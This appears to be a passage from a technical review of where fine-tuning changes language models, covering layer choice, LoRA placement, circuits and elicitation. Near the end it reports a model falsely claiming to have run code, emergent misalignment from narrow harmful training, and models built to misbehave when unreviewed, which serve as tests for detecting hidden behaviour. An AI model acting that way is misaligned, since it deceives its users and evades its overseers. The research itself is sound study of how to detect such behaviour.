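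Hase and colleagues ran further experiments that largely avoid this problem. They edited the same facts with MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and with ordinary gradient training of one or five layers, limited to small changes. They also varied the goal. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased the fact, strengthened it, or trained the model to give the answer it had given to the noisy prompt. In a fifth variant, fact forcing, they trained the model to produce the correct answer from the noisy prompt, which closely imitates causal tracing.

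Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The relation was clearest when they combined fact forcing with gradient training, where it was statistically significant but too weak to help anyone choose a layer. The main result also held for a second dataset, for the smaller GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

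Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing may also help with other choices, such as which token to target, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, which tracing had picked out. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts about single facts, in models with up to 6 billion parameters, so their results don't settle what happens when a model learns a skill from thousands of examples.

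A different way of measuring location did predict some effects of training, though this was in image classifiers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) studied shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but not in general, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it. The researchers trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a planted shortcut, and made each pair share some blocks of layers. They then used the errors on clean images to measure how much each group of blocks contributed to the shortcut.

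Next, they retrained the networks with a different learning rate in one or two blocks, or with all but one block frozen. A regression that included their location measures explained 32% of the variation in how well freezing reduced the shortcut's harm. It explained 36% for raising the learning rate and 54% for lowering it. For weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, it explained at most 7%, and the location measures made no detectable contribution. The regressions also took account of whether a block was first or last, so the location measures account for only part of the variation explained.

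Tsoy and Konstantinov measured location by training blocks under different conditions, so it is less surprising that their measures predicted the results of more training. Causal tracing changes activations in a finished model and involves no training.

### Models that mix attention with recurrence

Some newer language models combine attention with recurrent components, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small models of this kind. Qwen3.5-0.8B is sequential, with recurrence in 18 of its layers and ordinary attention in the other six. Falcon-H1-0.5B is parallel, with each of its 36 layers running both kinds of component on the same input and adding the results.

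Both models depend far more on their recurrent part than on attention when they run. Borobia and colleagues found earlier that removing the recurrent part multiplied perplexity by more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing attention. If the most important part were the best one to train, adapters on the recurrent components should do best. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on 2,000 of its problems with rank-16 adapters in different parts of the model.

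| Adapters on | Qwen3.5-0.8B: parameters (millions) | Qwen3.5-0.8B: GSM8K (%) | Falcon-H1-0.5B: parameters (millions) | Falcon-H1-0.5B: GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.7 | 0 | 38.3 |
| Attention | 1.1 | 39.8 | 2.2 | 55.5 |
| Recurrent part | 4.4 | 14.8 | 2.5 | 46.9 |
| MLP | 5.3 | 38.3 | 5.3 | 50.8 |
| Attention and MLP | 6.4 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 49.2 |
| Recurrent part and MLP | 9.7 | 20.3 | 7.8 | 50.8 |
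| All three | 10.8 | 37.5 | 11.5 | 50.4 |

Training the recurrent part alone lowered the sequential model's score by 14.8 points. It raised the parallel model's score by 8.6 points, but every other placement raised it more. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the ranking of parts by importance reverses when the parts are ranked as places to train. They suggest that the recurrent part of the sequential model is too finely tuned to tolerate changes, and that changing it corrupts the input to everything after it. In the parallel model, changing one component does not alter the input of the component beside it.

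The results for Qwen don't fit this explanation very well, because training the recurrent part was neither necessary nor enough to cause the collapses. Adapters on attention and the MLP, which left the recurrent part untouched, caused the same 14.8-point loss, while adapters on all three parts produced a 7.8-point gain. After training on general conversations instead of mathematics, the model scored 24.2% on GSM8K with recurrent adapters, 25.8% with attention adapters and 14.1% with adapters everywhere.

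GSM8K was also the only one of the four tests reported in detail that required the model to write out a solution. The other three are multiple choice, and their scores barely changed when the GSM8K score collapsed. A fault in how the model writes its answers could therefore explain the collapse just as well as a loss of mathematical ability.

The comparison in Falcon is fairer because the attention and recurrent adapters have similar numbers of parameters, and attention still leads by 8.6 points. But the recurrent adapters left out the output projection because including it had made training unstable. Each result comes from a single training run, and the GSM8K tests used only 128 to 256 questions, so chance could move a score by three or four points.

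Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) later tested two of these placements in *Auto-Features*, using Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model from the same family. They trained it to find the phrase in a car advertisement that mentions a given feature, such as heated seats. With adapters on every linear module, it scored 64.54% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Without adapters on the recurrent components, it scored 64.49%, a difference smaller than the noise between repeated evaluations of the same weights.

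The second placement, the combination of attention and MLP, had ruined GSM8K performance in the 0.8-billion-parameter model but did no harm in the larger one, and neither did adding the recurrent part. Both versions trained the MLPs in all 32 layers, though, which may have been enough to learn the task whatever else was trainable. Ventirozos and colleagues also used a very different task and only one split of their data, so the tie doesn't show that model size alone explains the different results.

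### Located components against random ones

None of these hybrid-model experiments included a random-site baseline, but *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did. It tested "locate-then-update", a common procedure in which a researcher finds a task's circuit in the pretrained model, then trains only that circuit. A circuit is the set of components and connections that perform most of the computation for a task. The components here are small, such as the query matrix of a single attention head.

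Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on five tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and choosing the right pronoun, while also training it to keep its ability to answer the science questions in OpenBookQA. They compared full fine-tuning with training only 800 located components and with training only 800 random ones, drawn in the same proportions from attention and the MLP. Both restricted versions did better than full fine-tuning, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones.

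They repeated the comparison on arithmetic, varying the number of trained components across nine values from 500 to 4,000. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with located components and from 72% to 75% with random ones. They report that locating components began to help at 3,000 to 3,500, but by then nearly 80% of all the model's components were being trained, so the training was barely selective.

Their explanation is that the circuit moves during training. To measure this, they estimated the causal effect I of every connection before and after fine-tuning and added up the differences:

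$$\text{circuit distance}=\sum_{i\to j}\left|I_{\text{after}}(i\to j)-I_{\text{before}}(i\to j)\right|$$

If one connection's effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the two changes add up to a distance of 0.8. A researcher who had trained only the first connection would have frozen the second, which has the larger effect after fine-tuning.

Circuits moved in every task, even when Chen and colleagues used only questions that the model already answered correctly. Attention usually moved more than the MLP. It moved about twice as far on two tasks about copying or reversing patterns, and two and a half to three times as far on two sets of factual questions. On the pronoun task, the MLP moved slightly more.

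Some of this movement may be measurement noise. When Chen and colleagues calculated circuits from two random samples of the same task, the rank correlation between them was only 0.45 for attention in the arithmetic task. They interpret low agreement as a sign that the model hasn't finished learning, but it also means the location of an attention circuit depends heavily on which examples the researcher uses.

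A further experiment supports their explanation more directly. They fully fine-tuned the model, found the circuit in the fine-tuned version, and then trained only that circuit's components in the original pretrained model. On arithmetic, this improved performance on both the new task and the retained one. The method is impractical because it requires the full training run it is meant to replace. But the result suggests that the components that compute the task after fine-tuning are better places to train than those that compute it beforehand.

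Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why other researchers had reported success with located components. Many of those studies involved factual knowledge, which they associate with the MLP, where circuits move less. They therefore trained the model to unlearn either hazardous biology or induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Higher is better in every row of the table.

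| Material to unlearn | Measure (%) | Full fine-tuning | Random components | Located components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Forgetting the target | 68.5 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| | Keeping OpenBookQA | 46.7 | 44.1 | 45.7 |
| Induction | Forgetting the target | 87.3 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| | Keeping OpenBookQA | 32.4 | 35.9 | 36.7 |

Location helped slightly more with biology, as they predicted. Even so, its advantage over random choice was at most two points.

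### Predicting which parts will matter

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), who also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, then tried to predict the later circuit without a full training run. They start with attribution patching, which gives a quick estimate, E, of the causal effect of one part of the model. A brief trial run, using 1% of the training data and 1% of the normal learning rate, changes the model's weights θ by a small amount Δθ.

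The method assumes that full training will continue in roughly the same direction, K times as far. It calculates how steeply the part's importance rises or falls along that path, both at the start and at the projected end, and averages the two slopes:

$$E_{\text{future}}\approx E(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Here S is the gradient of E with respect to the weights. Suppose a part has an importance of 0.2 now, and each step of size Δθ raises it by 0.01 at the start and by 0.03 after 100 steps. Averaging these two rates gives a predicted importance of 0.2 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.2. A part whose importance stays at 1.0 would rank above it now but below it after training. The method averages the predictions for ten values of K because nobody knows in advance how far training will go.

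Chen, Zhu and Wang used the scores in two ways on Mistral-7B. In one, they trained only the highest-scoring 20% of individual weights. In the other, they put a LoRA adapter on each matrix, with ranks from 1 to 32 and higher ranks for more important matrices. They compared their predictions with random choice, scores from the pretrained model, and scores from directly after the trial run. The table gives accuracy in percent.

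| How they chose | Weights: logic | Weights: language | Weights: arithmetic | Ranks: logic | Ranks: language | Ranks: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3 | 94.0 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 95.0 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 76.4 |
| Pretrained model | 87.5 | 95.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 96.3 | 83.5 |
| After the trial run | 92.8 | 96.1 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
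| Prediction | 98.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

The predicted scores came first or tied for first in every column. On arithmetic, choosing individual weights by prediction gave 43 points more than choosing them by their importance in the pretrained model. Most of this gain came from the trial run, since choosing weights by scores taken straight after it already gave 31 points more than using the pretrained scores. For LoRA ranks, predicting further ahead added only 0.4 points on arithmetic. Prediction helped more on harder problems, with more digits or steps, where the simpler scores did much worse.

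The pretrained scores also beat random choice on arithmetic, by 12 points for weights and 7 for ranks. This conflicts with the result in *Navigating by Old Maps* for the same base model. But the pretrained scores had no clear advantage on the logic or language tasks.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Full fine-tuning reached only 15.7% on arithmetic, well below the score from training a random fifth of the weights, which suggests the training settings suited it poorly. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have favoured some sites over others. The language scores for the prediction method are exactly ten points higher here than in the main results of *Beyond Static Interpretability*, so one set probably contains a mistake. The tasks also had very short answers, often a single token.

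The prediction's success is also weaker evidence about computation than it seems, because the method combines a score for causal importance with information about the direction of training. A part could rank highly because it will perform the computation, or because the loss has a large gradient there. *Navigating by Old Maps* reports that circuits moved less when researchers used gradients to help locate components, which is consistent with either explanation.

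### Choosing layers by removing them

The best evidence for training the parts of the pretrained model that compute a capability comes from Adaptive-LoRA, which *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* proposes. The method scores each layer without gradients or a trial run. It sets the layer's attention output to zero and measures the change in the probability of the model's preferred next token, then does the same for the MLP. The layer's score is the sum of the two changes, averaged over about 30 inputs. If the probability is 0.8 normally, 0.5 without the layer's attention and 0.3 without its MLP, that input contributes 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

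The method then puts adapters on the highest-scoring layers. The 25% lower perplexity mentioned earlier, compared with choosing layers at random, came from putting adapters on 12 layers of a 36-layer model trained on Chinese instructions. Those layers also gave 12.4% lower perplexity than the first 12 layers and 17.8% lower than the last 12, so the method did more than favour one end of the network.

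The 25% gap, or 4.10 perplexity points, was the largest at any number of layers tested. It implies a perplexity of about 16.4 for the random layers and 12.3 for the chosen ones. The first 12 and the last 12 layers also beat the random selection, so the random layers may have been an unusually poor set. Adapters on all 36 layers gave a perplexity of 5.75, less than half that of the chosen 12. The choice of layers clearly mattered when only 12 were trained, but a good choice fell far short of making up for leaving out the other two thirds.

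By contrast, training fewer layers did not hurt performance on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The next table compares adapters on all layers with adapters on the top 30%, at the same rank.

| Model | All layers (%) | Chosen layers (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.1 | 38.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.9 | 59.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9 | 68.8 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 61.2 | 62.4 | 1.2 |
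| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 87.1 | −0.2 |

These scores come from one seed. Averaged over three runs, the chosen layers scored higher even at 32 billion parameters, by 0.2 to 0.5 points depending on the amount of training data. The gains in the smaller models were uneven across tests. In Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all the improvement came from one test, PIQA, where accuracy rose from 60.6% to 73.8%. On five of the other seven tests, the chosen layers did slightly worse.

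The method looks stronger when parameter counts are roughly matched, but much of that advantage may come from higher rank. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-32 adapters on the eight chosen layers scored 62.2%, while rank-8 adapters on all 28 layers scored 53.1%. The rank-32 adapters had about 14% more parameters. Accuracy rose steeply with rank for every method, and adapters on all 28 layers reached 60.4% at rank 32. A run with eight random layers at rank 32 would show how much the choice of layers added.

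### Do important layers depend on the task?

Adaptive-LoRA chooses a new set of layers for each task because importance appeared to vary between tasks. The researchers trained adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on four datasets and found the seven most important of its 24 layers for each. On average, two tasks shared about four of these layers, an overlap of 39.5% (the layers in both sets divided by the layers in either). Two random sets of seven would share about two, an overlap of roughly 17%. The first three layers were among the top seven for all four tasks.

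Scores for the same task also vary. When the researchers repeated the calibration on a 3-billion-parameter model with different samples of 30 inputs, the chosen layers overlapped by about 65%. This was a separate experiment, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but part of the apparent difference between tasks is probably sampling error.

The layer scores changed less during training than the circuits in *Navigating by Old Maps*. Across five adapter configurations, the frozen model's scores correlated with importance after training at 0.63 to 0.89. A layer contains many components, so a circuit can move between heads without making one layer much more important than another. Zeroing a layer's output also removes everything the layer did before fine-tuning, which would make the scores look stable even if the newly learned part of the task had moved.

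Even in this study, the parts that carried the effect differed from the matrices that were trained. For the analysis of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers put adapters only on the query, key and value matrices. When they zeroed attention and MLP outputs in the fine-tuned model, the MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, although none of their weights had changed. This measure mixes what training added with what the MLPs already did. To better separate the two, the researchers replaced one output at a time with the output from a run without adapters, and again found that the MLPs carried part of the change.

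### Weighing the results by task, scale and baseline

The type of task doesn't explain the disagreement well. Chen and colleagues expect location to help with facts but not with skills, yet Hase and colleagues found almost no benefit for facts, and Chen, Zhu and Wang found a large one for arithmetic. How much room a task leaves for improvement seems more important. No choice of site can stand out when ROME succeeds at nearly every layer, or when every set of LoRA ranks scores above 99% on logic. This doesn't explain the conflicting arithmetic results in Mistral-7B, where neither study's scores were near the ceiling. One study trained a few hundred components while also protecting a second task, and the other varied the ranks of adapters throughout the model or trained a fifth of the weights, so either difference could be responsible.

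The effect of model size is hard to separate from other differences in these experiments. Adaptive-LoRA's advantage disappears at 8 billion parameters, but the two largest models tested also belong to a newer generation and start from much higher scores. The comparison between hybrid models has the same problem, because the larger model was trained on a different task.

The answer depends most on the choice of baseline. Beating adapters on all layers doesn't show that a method found the right layers, because training fewer layers can help even when they are picked at random, as it did in some experiments. Comparisons with random sites of the same size show a much smaller benefit from location. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, the chosen sites beat random ones by zero to two points. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, the advantage was seven to twelve points on arithmetic and about zero elsewhere.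 For Adaptive-LoRA, it was large when only a third of the layers could change, and necessarily vanished when all of them could. Knowing where the pretrained model computes a capability may therefore help when only a very small part of the model can be trained. But a site can train well even if the pretrained model didn't rely on it for the task, and can train poorly even if the model relied on it heavily.

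## Why can training in one place change what is computed in another?

Training one matrix changes the input to later parts of the network, so a frozen part can serve a different function even though its weights stay the same. Training a matrix can also fail because a frozen part elsewhere blocks its effect. A network with only two matrices is enough to show both effects.

### Swapping two outputs

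Let the network be

$$y = W_2W_1x, \qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

It doubles the first input and leaves the second alone, so (3, 5) becomes (6, 5). The new task is to swap the two outputs, so that (3, 5) becomes (5, 6). If an engineer freezes $W_1$ and trains $W_2$, the solution is

$$W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the engineer freezes $W_2$ and trains $W_1$ instead, the solution is a different matrix, but the network as a whole computes the same function:

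$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Nobody could tell from the inputs and outputs which matrix had changed. In the second solution, $W_2$ still doubles the first number it receives, but that number now comes from the second input. Given (3, 5), the new $W_1$ doubles the 3 and halves the 5, so it outputs (2.5, 6). $W_2$ then doubles the 2.5, which offsets the halving and gives 5. Training has moved the doubling of the first input from $W_2$ to $W_1$.

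Either solution is also a very small change in the LoRA sense. The difference between the new $W_1$ and the old one is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.5\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank one, and so does the change to $W_2$ in the first solution. A rank-1 adapter on either matrix could learn the swap.

### When a frozen part blocks the result

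Now suppose $W_2$ starts with 2 and 0 on its diagonal instead of 2 and 1, and the target function stays the same. Training $W_1$ alone can still get the first output right, but the second output is always zero because $W_2$ multiplies its second input by zero. Training $W_2$ alone still works.

$W_1$ can still rearrange the inputs as well as before. It fails only because $W_2$ is a bottleneck that discards one of the results, so the failure does not show that the swap belongs in $W_2$.

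A bottleneck can also come before the trained part. If $W_1$ discards the second input, no change to $W_2$ can recover it. In general, training $W_1$ alone can succeed only if $W_2$ can produce every output the task needs, and training $W_2$ alone can succeed only if $W_1$ produces different outputs for inputs that the task treats differently.

A partial bottleneck is harder to recognise. If the second diagonal entry of $W_2$ is 0.01, a solution exists, but one entry of $W_1$ has to grow from 0 to 200 instead of to 2. The gradient for that entry is also multiplied by 0.01. A training run of ordinary length would probably fail, but a much longer run or a higher learning rate might succeed.

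### Early and late changes in the residual stream

If an early adapter in a transformer adds a small vector s to the residual stream, and the later layers together compute a function f, their output changes by about

$$f(x+s)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,s$$

where J(x) describes how sensitive the frozen layers are to each direction in their input. Even if s is the same for every text, its effect can differ from one text to the next, because J depends on x.

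An attention adapter in an early layer could change what a later, frozen MLP outputs by changing its gate values. Suppose that the up matrix produces the value 5 in one channel, but the gate is 0. The MLP multiplies the two, so nothing gets through. If the adapter raises the gate to 1, the channel passes on the 5 that the frozen up matrix computed, and if it raises the gate to 2, the channel passes on 10. Lowering the gate to 0 would suppress the channel again. The adapter could also redirect a later attention head by changing the inputs to the head's frozen query and key matrices.

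A late adapter can only use what the earlier layers have written to the residual stream. If the stream already contains the next word in both English and French, a late change can favour one of them. This may be why training the last layer or two was enough to make models answer in the language of the question in *LinguaMap*. A late change cannot select a word that the earlier layers have not computed.

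That limit applies only to a single token. When a model generates text, each token it chooses becomes input for the whole network at the next step, so a small change in wording can change what is computed anywhere in the network. For example, if a late adapter makes the model write "let me check that" instead of giving an answer, the frozen early layers then process different text.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can give an existing signal a new effect. They studied how a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B backtracks, meaning that it stops and reconsiders an earlier step. They identified a direction in the original model's residual stream that causes backtracking when added to the reasoning model's residual stream, but not when added to the original model's. Fine-tuning apparently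 added the circuit that turns this existing direction into backtracking.

### How little the trained part can contain

Redirection is clearest when the trained part is too simple to perform the task. For example, a steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the residual stream for every input. It can't solve an equation because it is the same for every equation.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only steering vectors matched the performance of models fully tuned with reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks. These vectors are the same for every problem, so the frozen layers must have done all the computation that depended on the problem. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of how reasoning-trained vectors work, says that researchers widely regard steering vectors as amplifying features a model already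 has.

A similar result holds for image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) froze the image model SD3.5-M and trained only steering vectors with reinforcement learning. This produced a larger gain than the usual reinforcement learning did in two tuned versions of the model. Participants in a user study found the images about as good as those from the tuned models.

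A rank-1 adapter can do slightly more than a steering vector. With $a$ and $b$ as its two trained vectors, it computes

$$W'x = Wx+\alpha\,b\,(a\cdot x)$$

so it reads one number from its input and adds one fixed direction in proportion to that number. In 2025, Turner and colleagues used a single adapter of this kind to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. One of their datasets consists of risky financial advice. The adapter can't hold separate bad advice about medicine, law and everything else, so the frozen network has to supply the content.

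The adapter has few parameters, but it can still have a large effect on the residual stream because its output is multiplied by α divided by its rank. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trains a single rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with α set to 256, which gives a multiplier of 256. For comparison, it also trains rank-32 adapters on all target modules with α set to 64, which gives a multiplier of only 2.

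### Training only the normalisation layers

A normalisation layer rescales a network's activations to a standard range, then multiplies each feature by a trainable number, γ, and adds another, β. These numbers can't combine features, so training them alone seems unlikely to teach a network much. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested this on an image classifier with no learned abilities. They froze every other weight at its random starting value and trained only γ and β.

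A 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image classification test with ten classes, when only its γ and β values were trained. These are 8,300 numbers, or 0.48% of its parameters. Training all the parameters gave 93.3%. An 866-layer network reached 82% with only γ and β trained. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network trained this way had the right answer among its top five guesses 32% of the time.

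The results depended on the kind of parameter trained. When Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature, the same number of parameters as γ and β, the best scores were 56% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they had to train between 8 and 16 random weights per feature to match the score from training γ and β. A single γ controls a whole feature, while a single weight changes only one of the feature's inputs.

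Training also set between a quarter and a third of the γ values close to zero, and setting them exactly to zero didn't reduce accuracy. The network worked partly by switching off random features that weren't useful.

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved how far this can go. Take any target network g with l layers of width d that uses ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. Then take a random network f with 2l layers, whose widths alternate between d² and d. With probability 1, there are values of γ and β for which

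$$f(x)=g(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x\|\le 1$$

The main idea is visible without the nonlinearity. Two random matrices with d² scaled features between them multiply to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d^2}\gamma_k\,u_kv_k^\top$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the random weights leading out of and into feature k. A d × d matrix has d² entries, so matching it means solving d² linear equations for d² unknown values of γ. Random weights almost certainly make these equations solvable.

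In the theorem, the random network needs about as many γ values as the target network has weights. If d is 100 and l is 10, the target has 100,000 weights, so the random network needs about 100,000 γ values, plus 20 million frozen weights. The proof shows that suitable γ values exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

### Training randomly chosen weights

Pretrained language models need much less. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained only randomly chosen individual weights in the query and value matrices of OPT, an older family of language models. They tested three model sizes on 11 language tasks, with 1,000 training examples for each task. The table shows the average scores and the share of each model's parameters that they trained.

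| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Random 0.1% | Random 0.01% | Random 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 62.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| OPT-1.3b | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| OPT-13b | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

Xu and Zhang point out that larger models tolerate sparser masks, but the absolute number of trained weights explains their results at least as well as model size does. About 130,000 weights make up 0.001% of the largest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.1% of the smallest, and training that many brings all three within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning. With about 13,000 trained weights, the smallest model falls 1.8 points short and the middle one 3.5.

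These runs succeeded only with unusually high learning rates, up to 0.1 for the sparsest masks. Xu and Zhang found that sparser masks led to solutions farther from the starting weights, much as a partial bottleneck does in the two-matrix network. Sparse masks did badly at the low rates that suit full fine-tuning, but they improved steadily with longer training. An experimenter who used one standard rate for every method would have wrongly concluded that these weights couldn't learn the tasks.

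The arrangement of the trained weights also mattered. When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of each matrix instead of scattered weights, scores were lower and fell faster as they trained fewer weights. Scattered weights connect to nearly every input and output of a matrix, so training them can adjust more of the routes through it.

### Eliciting an ability or building one

If so little training is enough, this suggests that the model already had the ability and that training only brought it out, rather than teaching the model something new. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal "wrapper" on top, which could make a capability seem lost. Further training on a task that needed the capability restored it within a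 few gradient steps.

But training only a small share of the parameters doesn't prove elicitation. Frankle and colleagues trained less than 1% of a network that had no abilities to elicit. Better scores don't distinguish elicitation from teaching either, because both can raise accuracy from the same starting point.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information training has to supply. The loss on an example, expressed in bits, is the number of bits needed to encode its answer using the model's predictions. Their measure adds up how much worse the model does on each new training example than the finished model does on test data:

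$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it. Suppose that two models both start at 3 bits per answer and end at 1 bit, after 1,000 examples. If one gets there after two examples, its total is 2 + 2 = 4 bits. If the other improves at a steady rate throughout, its total is about 1,000 bits. Their starting and final scores are the same, but only the first looks like elicitation.

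*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, science questions, reading comprehension and other tasks. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. But learning the expected answer format also makes loss drop quickly early in training, and Donoway and colleagues distinguish this from gaining a capability.

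*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of it takes thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with controls. It compared training a random share of a model's LoRA parameters on examples of a behaviour with training all of them. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training 5% of the parameters on this behaviour recovered 64% of the full effect. The controls were angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. Training the same share on these recovered none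 of their full effect.

Their best evidence comes from pairs of models that they built. In each pair, one model had learned to misbehave when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and the other had learned to behave well regardless. Ten attempts to provoke the bad behaviour did not distinguish the two models, but training a small share of their parameters on open examples of the behaviour did, because the model that had already learned it picked it up faster. For most behaviours, the difference was greatest when 3% to 10% of the parameters were trained. Neither model learned anything when too few were trained, and the difference disappeared when too many were.

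A model can fail this test even when it has the ability in question. Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so readily with 5% of the LoRA parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. It presumably knew Greek already but had no tendency to reply to English in Greek. "Already in the model" can therefore mean that the model has the knowledge, can use it when asked, or is inclined to use it unprompted, and these probably need different amounts of training. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often their test gives a wrong answer.

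### How many bits a reward supplies

Reinforcement learning gives a model much less information than worked solutions do. Thinking Machines makes the argument for policy-gradient methods, in which the model writes a solution τ, receives a reward, and updates its weights in proportion to

$$G=\nabla\log p(\tau)\times\text{advantage}$$

The advantage is how much better the reward was than the average for that problem. The gradient term depends only on the model and what it wrote. Information about which solutions are good therefore enters only through the advantage, which carries at most about one bit if answers are graded only as right or wrong.

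At that rate, the rewards in the MATH experiment supplied at most the 320,000 bits mentioned earlier. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so these adapters could store about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times what the rewards supplied. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise random sequences and also measured 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, though the true capacity may be higher.

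A right-or-wrong reward can carry far less than one bit of information per attempt. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the reward carries about 0.08 bits on average. If the model never succeeds, the reward carries no information and the model learns nothing. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore has to start from something the model can already do occasionally, which is one reason to expect it to bring out existing abilities more than it teaches new ones.

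Supervised training supplies more information than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines puts the usual loss at around one bit per token, so 10,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens each could contain up to 10 million bits. Much of that is incidental wording. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such solutions has to store both relevant and irrelevant details because nothing marks which ones matter. With 120 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 95% on GSM8K through reinforcement learning but only 84% through supervised training.

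The bit count doesn't rule out new computation, because 320,000 bits is 40 kilobytes, enough for a fairly substantial computer program. The 13-parameter adapter is stronger evidence against it, since it holds only 208 bits, or 26 bytes. In separate runs on harder mathematics, 13 parameters raised the same model's average over six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

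The form of these updates limits them further. For each matrix, Morris and colleagues fixed the two input directions it amplifies most and the two output directions it maps them to. Training could change only how the matrix maps those two inputs to those two outputs.

An adapter this small can't have memorised the training problems either. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same type of adapter to prove guarantees about performance on new problems. In the simplest version of such an argument, an adapter described by k bits and trained on n problems has, with 95% confidence, a gap between training and true accuracy of at most

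$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 208 bits and GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, the gap is at most about ten percentage points.

### What a small or badly placed change can't do

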